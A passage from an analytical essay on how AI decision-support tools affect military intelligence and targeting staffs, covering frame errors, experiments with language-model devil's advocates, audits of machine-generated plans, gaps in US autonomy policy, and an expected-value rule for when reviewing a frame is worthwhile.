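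The measure still depends on which hypotheses are on the list. In the border example, one medical sign has a weight of 0.70 (using base-10 logarithms) in favour of a bluff if the only alternative is an exercise. Adding invasion to the list cuts this to 0.13, because "not a bluff" now includes invasion, which predicts the sign well. The sign's weight in favour of invasion is 1.26. An analyst using a list that omits invasion would therefore see strong evidence for a bluff, even without being given a recommendation.

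A recommendation can also be useful because it conflicts with what people already think. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support for medical emergencies on trained clinicians. A summary of the information did not significantly improve their diagnoses, but adding a recommendation improved their decisions. The suggested reason is that clinicians under pressure look for evidence that supports their first idea, and they can find it in a summary. A conflicting recommendation forces them to think again. Something similar happened in the Army staff college war game, where planners noticed their assumption about air support only because the model's result looked wrong.

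*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared five designs, from no AI to evidence without a recommendation, by having 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a text. It measured how well they could tell the two cases apart separately from how readily they answered yes. This distinction matters for warning because people who are equally good at telling cases apart can still make different errors. Suppose two analysts each review 50 real threats and 50 harmless events. One misses ten threats and raises ten false alarms. The other says yes more readily, and misses five threats but raises about 17 false alarms. They are equally good at telling threats from harmless events, so which analyst a headquarters should prefer depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

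*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) says evaluative AI is meant to support the way people naturally reason by letting them explore competing hypotheses and weigh the trade-offs. Exploring takes time, though, and Miller accepts that recommendations may work best for decisions at scale. A reviewer with 14 minutes per target could hardly explore four hypotheses about each one, but a planning staff could do it once for the whole campaign. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes having several AI models with different sources argue over the hypotheses. That could add missing hypotheses, but the paper sets out a research agenda rather than a tested tool.

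### Language models as devil's advocates

The most encouraging experiment on AI and group decisions appeared in November. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to pick the best of three job candidates by text chat. Each member knew some facts that the others didn't, and each person's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group could identify the best one only by pooling their facts.

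In two thirds of the groups, a language model followed the chat. Depending on the conversation, it summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, or argued for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. It was not given the facts about the candidates or told which one was best. Every member chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups (33%) without the model and in 52 of 92 groups (57%) with it. The result was the same whether the model wrote to each member privately or to the whole group, though participants liked the public version better.

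The experiment can't show that the devil's advocacy caused the improvement, because the model also gave summaries and prompts. The score counted only unanimous correct votes, and groups with the model were much more likely to be unanimous, so part of the gain may have come from getting people to agree. The comparison groups had no facilitator, and a competent chairperson might have done as well as the model.

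Information in intelligence work is often divided in this way. One person knows about barges, another knows how much food the army needs, and a third knows how few trucks are crossing the river. A model that prompts the quiet imagery analyst to speak could be valuable even if it has no information about canals. But participants in the experiment never had to think of a candidate beyond the three they were given.

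Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, put 48 people into groups of three seniors and one junior, and gave the seniors a say in the junior's pay. A language model argued against the emerging view after about every eight messages. Both seniors and juniors reported more satisfaction with the process and the result. The juniors' rating of how safe they felt speaking up rose only from 3.7 to 4.1 on a seven-point scale, which could be chance, and remained far below the seniors' rating. The main results were self-reports, so they don't show whether the decisions improved.

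Nemeth's reasoning implies that a language model should make a poor dissenter, because everyone knows it was told to disagree. But a model costs little and has no career to risk by disagreeing. None of these experiments compared a model with a sincere human dissenter, which is the comparison a headquarters would most need before replacing human dissenters with models.

### Before and after consulting the model

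A staff can write down its own frame before it asks a model for help. Half a page would be enough to list the goal, the options, the possible explanations, and what the staff expects to see in the coming week. At the Army War College, the team that asked for an AI plan as soon as the rules allowed had no such page to compare the plan with. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when a design made them think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's, but they liked these designs less. Writing down a single explanation could also make the staff less willing to question it, so the page should contain at least two.

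The staff can then ask the model for several frames instead of one plan, as Denzel's colleagues did in Japan. It then helps to ask what each frame predicts that the others don't. For example, the frame "supplies move by water" predicts wear on the canal's landing stages, which an aircraft can photograph. Without such predictions, a longer list of frames mainly gives people more to read, and it may look so complete that they stop looking for others.

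White wants commanders to order random "cognitive audits", in which staffs rebuild by hand the reasoning behind a machine-generated plan. He also wants special teams to try to deceive their own side's AI before the enemy does. He reports no trial of either idea, but some rough figures suggest how much time audits might take. During the Iran campaign, US forces struck about 342 targets a day. Auditing 5% of them, or about 17 targets, at four hours each would take 68 hours a day, more than a quarter of the time of 20 reviewers on 12-hour shifts. If one target in ten rested on an out-of-date label, a random sample of 17 would have an 83% chance of including at least one such target.

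Where the auditors start makes a big difference. If they begin with the 50 items on the screen, they will examine the tool's reasons for listing trucks and bridges, whereas beginning with the objective and the raw photographs gives them a chance of noticing that most of the drones flew over roads.

*Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), from the UK's defence science laboratory, Dstl, recommends first asking what analysts are trying to find out and why anyone produced the data. Crime figures, for example, partly show where police officers chose to write things down, because an officer who prevents a fight with a quiet word creates no record. The guidance also warns that buyers who don't understand the work may commission software that fails to "answer the real intelligence problem".

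Dstl acknowledges that although AI may cut a decision from weeks to minutes, analysts lose some of the time saved when they have to work out how it reached its answer. Dstl does not want constant doubt either, because training that focuses on bias can replace healthy scepticism with "overwhelming self-doubt", and a soldier who sees an enemy raise a gun has no time to test alternative explanations.

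In *Fighting with Data*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) argues that a good track record isn't enough reason to trust AI-made plans, because the best available plan can still fail and a worse one can succeed by coincidence. He proposes judging the people, software and data together by how well they fit the environment. The combination should make the battlefield easier to understand, help people form plausible explanations, and improve with feedback.

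His opening example is close to reframing. Software flags a group of armoured vehicles as an anomaly, too spread out for defence and too irregular for attack. Soldiers guess that it may be a feint, or may be guarding something valuable, and search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either explanation. The example is imaginary, but a buyer could test whether a staff using the system comes up with explanations it would otherwise have missed.

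### What the rules require

Directive 203 requires US intelligence analysts to consider alternative explanations, and a 2004 law made the Director of National Intelligence responsible for ensuring that agencies carry out alternative analysis. These rules cover analysts' work, but it is less clear what they require when software passes a ranked list straight to a targeting staff.

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive does not cover decision-support tools, so software can find a target, rank it and suggest a weapon without that review, as long as the strike is left to a person. The laws of war still apply,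 including the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

Extending the directive to these tools would close the formal gap but might do little to help reviewers question the frame, because a reviewer with two buttons is arguably already exercising judgment. More specific requirements would help more. A tool could have a third button for "wrong question", with someone responsible for reading the comments. It could list the areas its sensors didn't cover. Reviewers could also check a random sample of what it discarded, and twenty items a day, at 14 minutes each, would take under five hours.

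### When challenge becomes noise

"Analysis, War, and Decision" (1978), by the political scientist Richard Betts, is the classic warning about such remedies. A more sensitive warning system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, and people who hear many false alarms respond less to the next one. A permanent devil's advocate can become a ritual that everyone expects and ignores. Presenting leaders with every view may leave them free to choose the one they already held. Betts thought procedural reforms could bring only modest improvements.

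Suppose a challenge unit writes ten papers a year, one of which is right, and the headquarters properly investigates 80% of the papers. On average, it investigates 0.8 correct papers a year. If the unit expands and writes 50 papers, two of which are right, but the headquarters properly investigates only 30%, the average falls to 0.6. The headquarters then corrects fewer real problems even though the unit finds twice as many.

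Challenge also slows planning. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro ran an experiment with 25 groups to compare devil's advocacy with a method in which people argue for opposing plans. The devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions but took longer to finish. At worst, a staff never commits to anything, like the people in Dörner's simulations who jumped from one problem to the next.

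Betts's argument is strongest when every challenge requires a major response. If commanders have to call up the reserves each time they take a warning seriously, they will soon resent warnings. They will tolerate many mistaken challenges if each one requires only a reconnaissance flight.

### When is reframing worth the time?

A review of the frame is worth holding when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

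p × d × L > C + (1 − p) × f × M

Here p is the chance that the frame is seriously wrong, d is the chance that a review finds the error and the organisation acts on it, and L is the loss this would avoid. C is the cost of the review, including delay. The last term covers false alarms, where f is the chance that the review makes the staff abandon a sound frame and M is the harm that would do.

Suppose the air staff thinks there is a 10% chance that it has misunderstood how the enemy army gets its supplies, which would waste 20 days of bombing. A six-hour review has a 50% chance of correcting the mistake, so its expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.5 × 20, or one day. The review takes a quarter of a day. If the frame is sound, there is also a 5% chance that the staff abandons it anyway and loses four days, which adds an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.05 × 4, or 0.18 of a day. The total expected loss is 0.43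 of a day, which is less than the expected benefit, so the review is worth holding. If the other figures stayed the same, it would be worth holding whenever the chance of a misunderstanding was above about 4%.

Repeating the review the next morning would not be worthwhile. If the first review finds nothing, p falls to about 6%. The same people looking at the same evidence might have only a 10% chance of finding what they missed, so the benefit would be about 0.1 of a day, less than the delay alone. The staff should wait for a surprise before reviewing again. If road deliveries collapse but the enemy army keeps fighting normally, p might rise to 30%, and another review with that new evidence would be worth about three days.

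These inputs are guesses, but the rule can still show when the answer is obvious. If the staff would do the same thing under either frame, L is zero and there is no point in arguing about the frame. On a ship that may be under attack, even a minute's delay could do more harm than a review would do good. It is better to question that frame months earlier, when somebody can still put altitude on the large screens.

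By the same rule, a headquarters gains little from challenges it rarely acts on. If the air staff's review finds half of all errors but the commander acts on only one finding in ten, d is 0.05 and the expected benefit drops to 0.1 of a day. Writing more papers won't fix that. If the challengers can instead send one aircraft over the canal on their own authority, and a photograph of barges persuades the commander eight times in ten, the benefit rises to 0.8 of a day and requires only one flight.
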